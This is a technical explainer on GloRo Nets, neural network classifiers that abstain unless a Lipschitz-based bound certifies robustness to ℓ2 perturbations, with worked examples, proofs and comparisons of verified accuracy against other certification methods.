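# Globally robust neural networks that can abstain: GloRo Nets and the networks built on them

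## Background: perturbations, margins and Lipschitz constants

A GloRo Net (short for globally robust network) is a neural network classifier that can abstain. It has one output for each class and an extra output for abstaining. When an ordinary class scores highest, a bound computed inside the network proves that no change to the input up to a fixed size would alter the prediction. When the bound is too weak to prove this, the extra output scores highest and the network abstains. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University introduced the design in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), in response to a weakness of image classifiers that researchers had documented since 2013.

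A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network f with m classes takes a list of numbers x (for a picture, the brightness of each pixel in each colour) and outputs m raw scores, the logits f₁(x), …, f_m(x). The prediction F(x) is the class with the highest logit, and the margin is the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. A perturbation is a change added to the input. Its size here is its Euclidean length, or ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in x.

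### Adversarial examples and the defences that failed

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a trained network assign it a label they chose. For every network and image they tried, they found a misclassified image that a person could hardly tell from the original. They named these images adversarial examples.

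Ordinary noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Linear classifiers with no hidden layers also failed, at average distortions of 0.062 to 0.14, compared with 0.058 to 0.086 for networks with hidden layers, so depth was not the cause. Some of the adversarial examples also fooled networks other than the one they were made for, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

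An attacker who knows the network's weights can find such a change by following the gradient. The attacker computes how a measure of the network's error changes with each pixel, takes a small step in the direction that increases that measure, moves the result back within the allowed distance of the original image if needed, and repeats. The standard version of this attack is projected gradient descent (PGD).

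Many defences of the 2010s worked by making the gradient useless to attackers, often without their designers intending it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences without proofs accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference. Seven relied on this effect. A typical one cleaned the image before classifying it, using a step that gradients could not pass through. Since the cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, the attacker can run the cleaning step as normal but compute gradients as if it did nothing. With such methods, Athalye and his co-authors broke six of the seven completely and one partially; the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack. The other two defences trained the network on adversarial examples, which raises measured robustness but proves nothing about perturbations that the training attack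 does not find.

Evaluation improved after that, but defences still failed. By 2020 nearly every new defence came with tests against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for that defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen of these defences from the main machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of every one, using only well-known tools. The problem has continued with some recent defences that add a "dummy" class to the classifier but attach no proof to it. According to *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), tests overestimate these defences because standard attacks stop once they push an input into the dummy class, counting this as a success even though it doesn't harm the defender.

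Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judged in *Position* that robustness even to small, bounded perturbations remained largely unsolved. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) showed in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that the problem extends to commercial vision-language models, which they misled with slightly altered images, using attack techniques about a decade old.

Part of the trouble, as Athalye and colleagues point out, is that one successful attack refutes a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Even thorough testing cannot show this, but a proof can for a stated set of perturbations.

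### Local robustness

The property to prove is local robustness. A classifier F is ε-locally-robust at an input x if, for every input x′,

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x).

In words, the network makes the same prediction at every point in the ball of radius ε around x. A certificate is a computed proof of this for a particular x.

The definition requires a prediction to be stable, but not correct. If a network classifies an image of a 4 as a 9, a certificate at that image guarantees only that the network classifies every point in the ball as a 9.

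No useful classifier is locally robust at every input, because only a classifier that predicts the same class everywhere can be. If two inputs have different predictions, the straight line between them can be divided into steps shorter than ε. The prediction must change between two consecutive points on that line, and since those points lie within ε of each other, F is locally robust at neither. This holds for any ε > 0. Every classifier that predicts more than one class therefore has decision boundaries, where two classes tie for the highest logit. No method can certify the inputs in a strip next to each boundary, because a perturbation within ε can change their predictions. A GloRo Net abstains on these inputs.

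### From a margin to a safe radius

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that deciding local robustness exactly is NP-complete for networks built on ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. This rules out exact checks in near real time on networks of interesting size. Lipschitz constants give a faster test that may fail to certify a robust input but never certifies one that isn't robust.

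A function g has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K per unit of change in its input:

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

K limits how steep the function can be. Any larger number also satisfies the inequality, so in practice people compute an upper bound on the smallest valid K, and a smaller bound is more useful. For a differentiable function, the smallest valid K is the greatest length its gradient reaches anywhere in the domain. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews this standard result.

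Let g be the predicted class's logit minus a rival's, and let K be the Lipschitz constant of g (the margin Lipschitz constant). At distance d from the input x, g is still at least g(x) − K·d, so the rival's logit cannot equal the predicted class's until d reaches g(x)/K. The safe radius, within which the prediction cannot change, is the smallest of these distances over all rivals.

A linear classifier with two inputs and two classes shows this in numbers. Let the logits be

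f_A(x) = 2x₁ + 4x₂ and f_B(x) = −x₁ + 1.

At x = (1, 0.5) the logits for A and B are 4 and 0, so the prediction is A with a margin of 4. The difference between the logits is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1. Its gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, with length 5, so K = 5 and the safe radius is 4/5 = 0.8. The shortest way to change the prediction is to move straight against the gradient. A step of 0.8 in that direction leads to (0.52, −0.14), where both logits equal 0.48. Going any further that way flips the prediction to B, so the radius is exact for this classifier.

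Looser constants give smaller radii for the same prediction. Bounding each logit separately gives a constant of √20, about 4.47, for f_A and 1 for f_B. In the worst case, A falls and B rises at these full rates, so the margin shrinks by at most 5.47 per unit and the radius is 0.73. If only a single constant L is available for the whole output vector, here about 4.50, the radius is smaller still. The difference of two coordinates can change up to √2 times as fast as the vector, so the certified radius is the margin divided by L√2, or about 0.63 in this example. Brau and colleagues state this certificate as the central theorem of their tutorial. All of these radii are correct guarantees, but at ε = 0.7 the L√2 bound fails to certify a prediction that no perturbation of that size can change.

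A deep network is steeper in some places than others, and a global K has to cover the steepest. The certified radius therefore understates the true distance to the boundary, sometimes badly. Without a usable K, though, a large margin means very little. Brau's group plotted the margin around one photograph from the CIFAR-10 data set for an ordinary 56-layer network. It fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average drop of nearly 150 per unit. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, more than three times the distance at which the ordinary network failed.

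### What the accuracy figures measure

Papers in this field report three numbers for a network at a given ε. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack, usually PGD, has searched the ball of radius ε around each input. Verified-robust accuracy, or VRA, is the share it both classifies correctly and certifies at ε. Some authors call it certified robust accuracy.

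The fourth quantity, true robust accuracy, is the one we really want to know. It is the share of test inputs at which the prediction is correct and locally robust. Nobody can compute it for a large network, but VRA and accuracy under attack bound it. VRA is a lower bound because every input it includes is correctly classified and proven robust. It may leave out other robust inputs when the bound used to certify them is too loose, as happened with the linear classifier at ε = 0.7. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound because an input that survives PGD might still fall to a better attack.

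On MNIST at ε = 1.58, Leino and colleagues report that a network with standard training reached 99.0% clean accuracy, 45.4% accuracy under attack and 0.0% VRA. Their GloRo Net reached 97.0%, 81.9% and 62.8% on the same measures. The true robust accuracy of the GloRo Net is therefore between 62.8% and 81.9%, and that of the standard network is between 0% and 45.4%. We cannot tell from these figures how much of the GloRo Net's 19-point gap comes from loose bounds and how much from adversarial examples that PGD missed.

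All this assumes the certificate is sound. A program that underestimates K will certify inputs whose predicted class an attacker can still change, and the VRA it reports may then exceed the true VRA.

### Certificates that rest on sampling

Lipschitz certificates are deterministic, so the guarantee always holds if K is valid. The main alternative for ℓ2 perturbations is randomized smoothing, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, a 2026 paper, names these two approaches as the current leaders. Smoothing builds a new classifier from any existing one by adding Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifying each noisy copy, and returning the most frequent class. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most frequent classes have probabilities p_A and p_B, the returned class cannot change within a radius of (σ/2)·(Ψ⁻¹(p_A)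 − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)), where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The exact probabilities are unknown, so they are estimated from samples, using a lower bound on p_A that holds only with a chosen confidence. The experiments in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) include settings with 100,000 samples and an error allowance of 0.001. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and it is slow to produce. In the comparison by Leino and colleagues, smoothing took more than ten hours to certify the CIFAR-10 test set, while the GloRo Net took 0.4 seconds. Smoothing had the better VRA on that data set, 64.2% against 58.4%.

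### Test sets and radii

Results are comparable only on the same data set and at the same ε, and a few pairings have become customary. For MNIST the ℓ2 radii are 0.3 and 1.58. For CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (somewhat larger ones in 200 classes), Leino and colleagues used 36/255, or about 0.14, which was already the convention. Later papers often report several radii. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025), for instance, gives certified accuracy at 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 255/255 (that is, 1). The radii 36/255 and 1 are also used for ImageNet, the large benchmark with 1,000 classes.

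The fractions are out of 255 because a digital image has 255 steps between black and full brightness. A radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change a single colour value by 36 steps, or make smaller changes across the whole picture with the same total ℓ2 length. The table shows how much each value changes when the perturbation is spread evenly, for common image sizes.

| Data set | Values per image | ℓ2 radius | Change per value if spread evenly (steps of 255) |
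|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| MNIST | 784 | 1.58 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 36/255 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12,288 | 36/255 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet (224 × 224 pixels) | 150,528 | 1 | 0.66 |

The larger MNIST radius is demanding. The average distortion of 0.058 per pixel that defeated one of the 2013 networks corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 1.6, so a certificate at 1.58 rules out adversarial perturbations of roughly the size that Szegedy and colleagues needed. The usual radii for colour photographs are much smaller. At 36/255 on CIFAR-10, an evenly spread perturbation changes each value by less than one step on the 0–255 scale, which is too little for a viewer to notice.

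## The extra output and the proof that it certifies

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson built the comparison between a prediction's safe radius and ε into the network as an extra logit. The highest logit then determines whether the network abstains and, if not, which class it predicts. A program could instead run an ordinary classifier, compute the safe radius from the margin, and discard every prediction whose radius is less than ε.

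### Building the abstain logit

The construction takes an ordinary classifier f with m logits, called the underlying network, a radius ε, and, for each class i, an upper bound K_i on the Lipschitz constant of that class's logit. Leino and colleagues obtain K_i by multiplying bounds for the individual layers, but any valid upper bound works. For an input x, the computation has four steps.

1. Run the underlying network to get the logits y₁, …, y_m, and let j be the class with the highest one.
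2. For every other class i, compute a raised score, y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε.
3. Take the largest raised score. This is the abstain logit, y_⊥.
4. Append y_⊥ to the m original logits and return the output with the highest value.

Steps 2 and 3 in one line are

y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [ y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε ].

The formula comes from a worst case. Somewhere in the ball of radius ε around x, the logit of a rival class i might rise by K_iε, and the logit of j might fall by K_jε. Neither can move further than that. So the rival can draw level only if

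y_i + K_iε ≥ y_j − K_jε.

Adding K_jε to both sides leaves y_j alone on the right and the raised score on the left. The raised score therefore includes both the rival logit's possible rise and y_j's possible fall, so the network can compare it directly with the unaltered y_j. If even the largest raised score is below y_j, class j has the highest logit everywhere in the ball.

The maximum has to leave out class j. If it included class j, that class's raised score would be y_j + 2K_jε, which is above y_j whenever K_j and ε are positive, and the network would abstain on every input.

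The abstain logit has no weights of its own. It is computed from the other logits and their Lipschitz constants, unlike the dummy classes that some recent defences add without a proof. The original m logits are unchanged, so a user can still see the underlying prediction when the network abstains.

### An example with three classes

Suppose the logits for classes A, B and C are 4.0, 2.6 and 1.0, and their Lipschitz constants are 1.0, 1.5 and 0.8. The underlying network predicts A, with a margin of 1.4 over B.

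At ε = 0.5 the raised score of B is 2.6 + (1.5 + 1.0) × 0.5 = 3.85, and that of C is 1.0 + (0.8 + 1.0) × 0.5 = 1.9. The abstain logit is the larger of the two, 3.85. A's score of 4.0 is higher, so the GloRo Net outputs A.

At ε = 0.6 the raised score of B is 2.6 + 2.5 × 0.6 = 4.1. This exceeds 4.0, so the network abstains. The input and the underlying logits are the same as before, and only the size of the perturbation that an answer must withstand has changed.

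A is guaranteed to score higher than B within a radius equal to the margin divided by the combined constant, 1.4/2.5 = 0.56. For C, the radius is 3.0/1.8, or about 1.67. A must outscore both classes, so the network predicts A instead of abstaining at every ε below the smaller radius, 0.56.

In this example the runner-up sets the abstain logit, but a class with a lower logit can set it instead if that logit can change fast enough. If C's constant were 6.0 instead of 0.8, its raised score at ε = 0.5 would be 1.0 + 7.0 × 0.5 = 4.5, and the network would abstain because of a class whose logit is 3 points below the top one.

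### Why an answer is a certificate

Write F(x) for the prediction of the underlying network, as before, and G(x) for the output of the GloRo Net, which is either a class or ⊥. Theorem 1 of Leino and colleagues is:

If G(x) ≠ ⊥, then G(x) = F(x), and F is ε-locally-robust at x.

The proof first shows that the two predictions agree. Suppose ⊥ does not win. Then some ordinary logit is strictly greater than y_⊥. It cannot belong to a rival i ≠ j, because K_i, K_j and ε are not negative, and so

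y_i ≤ y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε ≤ y_⊥.

Only class j remains. Hence y_j > y_⊥, and the GloRo Net predicts j, which is F(x).

Local robustness takes a little more work. Let x′ be any input with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε. By the definition of a Lipschitz constant, every logit satisfies

|f_i(x) − f_i(x′)| ≤ K_i · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ K_iε.

A chain of inequalities bounds the logit of any rival i at x′. The last column gives the values for class B in the example at ε = 0.5.

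| Step | Reason | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| f_i(x′) ≤ f_i(x) + K_iε | The rival's logit rises by at most K_iε | 2.6 + 0.75 = 3.35 |
| = f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)ε − K_jε | Add and subtract K_jε | 3.85 − 0.5 = 3.35 |
| ≤ y_⊥ − K_jε | y_⊥ is the largest raised score | 3.85 − 0.5 = 3.35 |
| < f_j(x) − K_jε | ⊥ did not win | 4.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| ≤ f_j(x′) | The logit of j falls by at most K_jε | at least 3.5 |

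The chain of inequalities gives f_i(x′) < f_j(x′) for every rival class i, so F(x′) = j. Since x′ could be any point in the ball, F predicts j everywhere there, which proves the theorem.

In the example, B's logit can rise to at most 3.35 within the ball, and A's can fall no lower than 3.5. At ε = 0.6, B's upper limit is 3.5 and A's lower limit is 3.4, so the fourth line of the chain no longer holds and the theorem gives no guarantee. There may still be no adversarial example, because the two logits might never reach their limits, or might reach them at different points of the ball.

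The theorem concerns the stability of F, so no perturbation within ε can make the underlying network predict B or C. The output of the GloRo Net can still change from A to ⊥ within the ball. In the example at ε = 0.5, A is only 0.15 above the abstain logit, and a perturbation of length 0.06 in an unfavourable direction could close that gap.

The proof uses no property of neural networks except the Lipschitz inequality, and it holds for any norm, as long as ε and the constants refer to the same one. It applies the inequality only to pairs of x and a point in the ball around x, so the constants need to be valid only inside that ball. Leino and colleagues note that the construction remains correct with such local constants. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) describes a local version, which appends the same extra entry to the logits but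 calculates it from information about the input's neighbourhood.

### Ties

Only the fourth line of the chain is a strict inequality. If y_j equalled y_⊥, the conclusion would weaken to f_i(x′) ≤ f_j(x′), and the rival class could tie with the predicted class at distance exactly ε.

Take a classifier of a single number x with logits f_A = x and f_B = −x, each with Lipschitz constant 1. At x = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, the logits are 0.5 and −0.5, and the abstain logit is −0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, which ties with A. At x′ = 0, exactly 0.5 away, both logits are 0, so the prediction depends on how the program breaks ties. Standard implementations pick the first class in the list, so they predict B if B is listed before A. The prediction at x = 0.5 is then not robust at ε = 0.5, and the GloRo Net has to abstain.

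An ordinary argmax routine returns the first of several equal maxima. Because ⊥ comes last in the list, the routine would return A here instead of abstaining. An exact implementation has to abstain when ⊥ ties for the maximum. Exact ties are rare, but an attacker can search for them. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that the published GloRo code mishandled equal logits and could certify an input lying on a decision boundary.

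*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) uses a different convention that is also sound. The network answers when y_j ≥ y_⊥, including ties, but the definition of local robustness covers only points strictly closer than ε. At a distance d < ε, the predicted class leads each rival by at least (K_i + K_j)(ε − d), which is positive if the constants are. In the one-number example, x′ = 0 is then outside the region that the certificate covers. The certificate can be wrong only if the network answers on ties and the definition of robustness also includes points at distance exactly ε.

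### A tighter version with margin constants

Adding K_i and K_j assumes that a single perturbation can raise the rival class's output and lower the predicted class's output, both at their maximum rates. For the linear classifier in the background section, this gave a constant of 5.47, although 5 was enough.

Leino and colleagues give a variant of the construction that replaces the sum with the margin Lipschitz constant K_ij of each pair of classes. The abstain logit becomes

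y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [ y_i + K_ijε ].

Their Theorem 4 states that the guarantee of Theorem 1 also holds for this variant. The GloRo Net's answer agrees with F for the same reason as before, since a rival's logit cannot exceed its own raised score. For robustness, let g = f_j − f_i be the lead of the predicted class over some rival i. If ⊥ does not win, then

f_j(x) > y_⊥ ≥ f_i(x) + K_ijε,

so g(x) > K_ijε. At any x′ within ε of x the lead has shrunk by at most K_ijε, which gives

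g(x′) ≥ g(x) − K_ijε > 0.

The predicted class is still ahead of i at x′, and the same argument covers every other rival.

This proof is shorter because it involves one quantity instead of two. It also contains Theorem 1 as a special case, since the difference between two logits can never change faster than the sum of their separate rates. K_i + K_j is therefore always a valid margin constant, though often not the smallest. With exact margin constants, the abstain logit is never higher than in the first version, so the network answers on every input it answered before, and usually on some more.

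If the margin constant for A and B in the three-class example were 2.0 instead of 2.5, the raised score of B at ε = 0.6 would be 2.6 + 2.0 × 0.6 = 3.8. This is below A's score of 4.0, so the network would answer A instead of abstaining. The largest certifiable radius would rise from 0.56 to 1.4/2.0 = 0.70. Class C would not limit this radius, because its score is 3.0 below A's and its margin constant is at most 1.8.

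| ε | y_⊥ with separate constants | Output | y_⊥ with margin constant 2.0 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.85 | A | 3.60 | A |
| 0.56 | 4.00 (tie) | ⊥ | 3.72 | A |
| 0.60 | 4.10 | ⊥ | 3.80 | A |
| 0.70 | 4.35 | ⊥ | 4.00 (tie) | ⊥ |
| 0.80 | 4.60 | ⊥ | 4.20 | ⊥ |

Margin constants look expensive, because a classifier with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs. The last layer of most classifiers makes them cheap. Usually that layer is linear, so each logit is

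f_i(x) = w_i · h(x) + b_i,

where h(x) is the output of the layers below, w_i is the list of weights for class i, and b_i is a constant. The difference between two logits is then

f_j(x) − f_i(x) = (w_j − w_i) · h(x) + (b_j − b_i).

The constants b_j and b_i drop out when we compare two inputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. So if K_h bounds the Lipschitz constant of h,

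|(w_j − w_i) · (h(x₁) − h(x₂))| ≤ ‖w_j − w_i‖ · ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ ‖w_j − w_i‖ · K_h · ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

A valid margin constant is therefore K_ij = ‖w_j − w_i‖ · K_h, the form Hu and colleagues use. K_h takes the most computation, but all pairs share it, and the only other computation for each pair is the norm ‖w_j − w_i‖. For a given input, the network needs only the m − 1 pairs that include the predicted class.

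The separate constants for the same network would be ‖w_i‖ · K_h and ‖w_j‖ · K_h, so the gain depends on the angle between the two weight vectors. Let K_h be 1 and let w_A and w_B have lengths 1.0 and 1.5, as in the example. If the vectors point in opposite directions, their difference has length 2.5, which equals the sum of the separate constants, so nothing is gained. The difference has length 2.0 when the angle is about 104 degrees. At a right angle its length is 1.80 and the certifiable radius is 0.78. If both vectors pointed the same way, the length would be 0.5 and the radius 2.8, because any perturbation that lowered A would also lower B.

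The L√2 bound cannot make these distinctions, because it gives every pair of classes the same constant.

### The check inside the forward pass

An external check could make the same decisions as the extra logit. The condition y_j > y_⊥ is the same as requiring every lead y_j − y_i to exceed K_ijε, and a few lines of code after the network could test that. Leino and colleagues write that abstaining is operationally no different from attaching a routine that returns only certified predictions.

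Tobler and colleagues trained a network for MNIST with the GloRo method, discarded the ⊥ output, and ran the comparison in a separate program written in Dafny, a language whose compiler checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The program needs only the logits, the margin constants and ε, not the input, and its proof covers every input that could have produced those logits. Checking one output takes about 8 milliseconds, including the time to read and print the numbers, and this is mostly independent of the network's size. At ε = 0.3 the program certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images, against 95.76% for the built-in ⊥ of the original code. Running the comparison separately gave them exact arithmetic and a machine-checked proof.

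The built-in version helps mainly during training. The abstain logit depends on the network's weights, through both the ordinary logits and the Lipschitz constants, so gradient descent can act on it. Training can treat ⊥ as a wrong answer, and each unwarranted refusal then pushes the weights towards larger margins or smaller constants. A separate verifier evaluates a trained model without changing its weights, so it cannot make the model more robust. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, a 2026 paper on verifying neural networks for wireless transmission, notes this limitation in its own verifier and addresses it by adding a GloRo-style penalty on the Lipschitz constant during training.

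The difference matters because verification after ordinary training works badly. Hu and colleagues say that it either takes too much computation or is too imprecise, and that this gets worse as models grow. The conventionally trained MNIST network's 0.0% VRA is an example of the imprecision.

The built-in check also takes very little compute. Once the constants are known, it needs one multiplication and one addition per rival class, followed by a maximum. Leino and colleagues compared three methods on the CIFAR-10 test set, using networks with the same architecture. The GloRo Net took 0.4 seconds. BCP, which computes a local Lipschitz bound for each image, took 5.8 seconds, and KW, which relies on a relaxed optimisation problem, took 2,515.6 seconds, or about 42 minutes. KW ran on a different graphics card, so its exact ratio to the others is unreliable, but it took several thousand times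 as long as the GloRo Net, so the ranking is clear. Memory use per image was 1.8 MB for the GloRo Net, 19.1 MB for BCP and 1,437.5 MB for KW.

Ordinary accuracy over the m + 1 outputs is the verified-robust accuracy, because ⊥ is never the correct label for a test image and the network outputs a class only with a certificate. Measuring verified-robust accuracy therefore requires no separate evaluation code.

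A complete verifier, as Brau and colleagues define it, produces a counterexample whenever the prediction is not robust. A GloRo Net that abstains gives no counterexample and leaves open whether one exists. Leino and colleagues suggest falling back on verification that takes more computation where the global bound is too weak.

### Changing the radius after training

The formula for y_⊥ includes ε, so every answer certifies one particular radius. An answer at ε = 0.5 also guarantees stability at every smaller radius, but the output alone is not enough to tell whether the certificate would extend to 0.6.

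The weights and the global constants do not depend on ε after training, so a user can change the radius without retraining by putting a new value into the formula. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's software library *gloro* takes ε as an argument when a user builds the network and lets the user reset it later. The library can also return the pairwise constants or the underlying predictions without ⊥, and it can freeze the constants after training so that the program need not compute them from the weights again.

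The training radius often differs from the test radius. For the MNIST results at ε = 1.58, Leino and colleagues trained with ε = 1.74, following earlier work in which a somewhat larger training radius improved verified accuracy.

Raising ε after training raises the abstain logit for every input but leaves the margins unchanged, so the network abstains on more inputs without becoming more robust. Lowering ε makes it abstain on fewer inputs, and an input that gets an answer at one radius gets the same answer at every smaller radius.

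A user who does not want to fix a radius ε in advance can leave out ⊥ and compute each input's safe radius from the ratios of the margins to the constants K_ij. The GloRo Net abstains exactly when the safe radius is at most ε. One pass over a test set therefore gives the verified-robust accuracy at every ε, which is the fraction of images that are correctly classified and have a safe radius greater than ε. Hu and colleagues use the same ratio in their training loss, with the true class in place of the predicted one.

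## One Lipschitz bound for the whole network, and why it can be enough

A GloRo Net abstains often unless its Lipschitz constants are small compared with its margins. Leino and colleagues compute the constants from the weights alone, so they hold for every input. Two groups had published evidence in 2018 that constants of this kind are too large to give useful certificates.

### Multiplying the layers

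If one function stretches distances by a factor of at most K₁ and the next by at most K₂, applying them in turn stretches distances by a factor of at most K₁K₂. A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

For a linear layer Wx + b, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix W can lengthen a vector. This is the spectral norm ‖W‖, which equals the largest singular value of W. Convolutions are linear too, so the same rule covers them. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. For a network with weight matrices W¹ to Wᵏ and ReLU in between, the bound is

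K ≤ ‖W¹‖ · ‖W²‖ · … · ‖Wᵏ‖.

The same product without the last layer gives K_h, the factor that all the margin constants share.

Because the bound is a product, it grows quickly with depth. Ten layers with a norm of 3 each give a bound of about 59,000, while ten layers with a norm of 1.1 give 2.6. Ordinary training does not limit the norms, so the bound tends to be nearer the first figure. Leino and colleagues found an upper bound of 54,000 for a conventionally trained MNIST network. Certifying a prediction of that network at ε = 1.58 would require a margin of about 85,000.

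### Estimating the norms during training

The network needs these norms at every training step because the abstain logit depends on them and the weights keep changing. Computing all the singular values of every layer would be slow, but the power method finds only the largest. It starts from any vector v, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most, and the length of Wv approaches the spectral norm.

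The matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has spectral norm √45, or about 6.7082. For the starting vector v = (1, 0), the length of Wv is 5. It rises to 6.6717 after one round of power iteration and 6.7077 after two.

Leino and colleagues keep each layer's vector v from one training step to the next. A single step changes the weights only a little, so the old vector is close to the right direction and a few rounds are enough to update it. They used five rounds per step for their main results. Storing the vectors takes about as much extra memory as the network needs to process a single image.

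The estimates approach the norm from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is slightly too small and cannot support a sound certificate. This does little harm during training. Leino and colleagues ran the method to convergence after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and used the converged constants for every verified accuracy they reported. After training, the constant needs to be computed to convergence only once and can then be used for every input.

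They found the corresponding product loose in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest single change.

### Where the product is too large, and what MinMax changes

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, showed that the product of the layers' spectral norms can be twice the true Lipschitz constant even for a simple function. The absolute value |x| has slope 1 or −1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), and the last layer adds the two ReLU outputs. Each layer has spectral norm √2, so the product is 2. The product is too large because it is computed as if both ReLUs were active at once, but for any x at least one of them outputs zero.

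A proof for the ℓ∞ version of the bound shows that, for some functions, no choice of weights makes the product of the layers' norms match the true Lipschitz constant. If a ReLU network has product k, then along any line through the input space, the total change in its slope plus the steepness at both ends is at most 2k. The function |x| has a true constant of 1, but its slope changes by 2 and the steepness at the ends adds another 2, so k is at least 2. The gap widens as a function bends more often. A zigzag whose slope switches ten times between 1 and −1 also has a true constant of 1, but its product must be at least 11.

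Huster and colleagues also trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST and penalised the product of the norms of its two weight matrices. Strengthening the penalty enlarged the certified region at first, but then reduced clean accuracy without improving the certificates further. Adding layers helped only slightly. The certificates were about as weak on the training data as on the test data, and Huster and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks could not represent a good enough function.

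MinMax is an activation function that avoids the problem with |x|. It pairs up the values in a layer and outputs the larger of each pair, then the smaller, so (−2, 3) becomes (3, −2). This is the two-element case of GroupSort, which sorts values within groups. Sorting never moves two vectors further apart, so MinMax has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the same as ReLU. But ReLU sets negative values to zero, while MinMax only reorders values. The actual steepness of a MinMax network can therefore come much closer to the product of its layers' norms.

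With MinMax, a network can compute |x| with layer spectral norms whose product is exactly 1. The first layer outputs (x/√2, −x/√2), and MinMax turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Both layers have spectral norm 1.

MinMax raised verified accuracy on every data set that Leino and colleagues tested. The table compares it with the better of their two ReLU versions and the better of two earlier methods, KW and BCP.

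| Data set | ε | GloRo, ReLU (VRA) | GloRo, MinMax (VRA) | Better of KW and BCP (VRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 94.6% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 51.9% | 62.8% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 51.0% | 58.4% | 51.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 15.6% | 22.4% | 20.1% |

Leino and colleagues write that GloRo Nets match or beat KW and BCP even with ReLU. Their figures support this on MNIST and, narrowly, on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet the ReLU version is 4.5 points behind BCP. Much of GloRo Nets' lead over KW and BCP therefore comes from the MinMax activation. KW and BCP were designed for ReLU and would need substantial changes to use MinMax, whereas a GloRo Net only needs the activation's Lipschitz constant. Using MinMax increased training time on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 to 6.9 seconds per epoch.

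### The case for local bounds

A second objection is that even an exact global constant can be far larger than the local constant a certificate needs. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found that the product of norms often gave certified radii close to zero on deep networks.

One of their alternatives, Fast-Lip, computes a local bound. It works out the range of values each neuron can take as the input moves within the ball. A ReLU whose input stays positive throughout the ball passes that input on unchanged, and one whose input stays negative outputs zero. Only the remaining neurons are uncertain, so the bound on the gradient is much smaller. On small networks, the certified radii from Fast-Lip and its companion method were within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact ones.

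*Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* takes a similar approach during training. It drops the rows and columns of the weight matrices that belong to neurons with constant output in the ball, then takes the spectral norms of what remains. Exact local constants can also be computed, but according to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), only for small networks.

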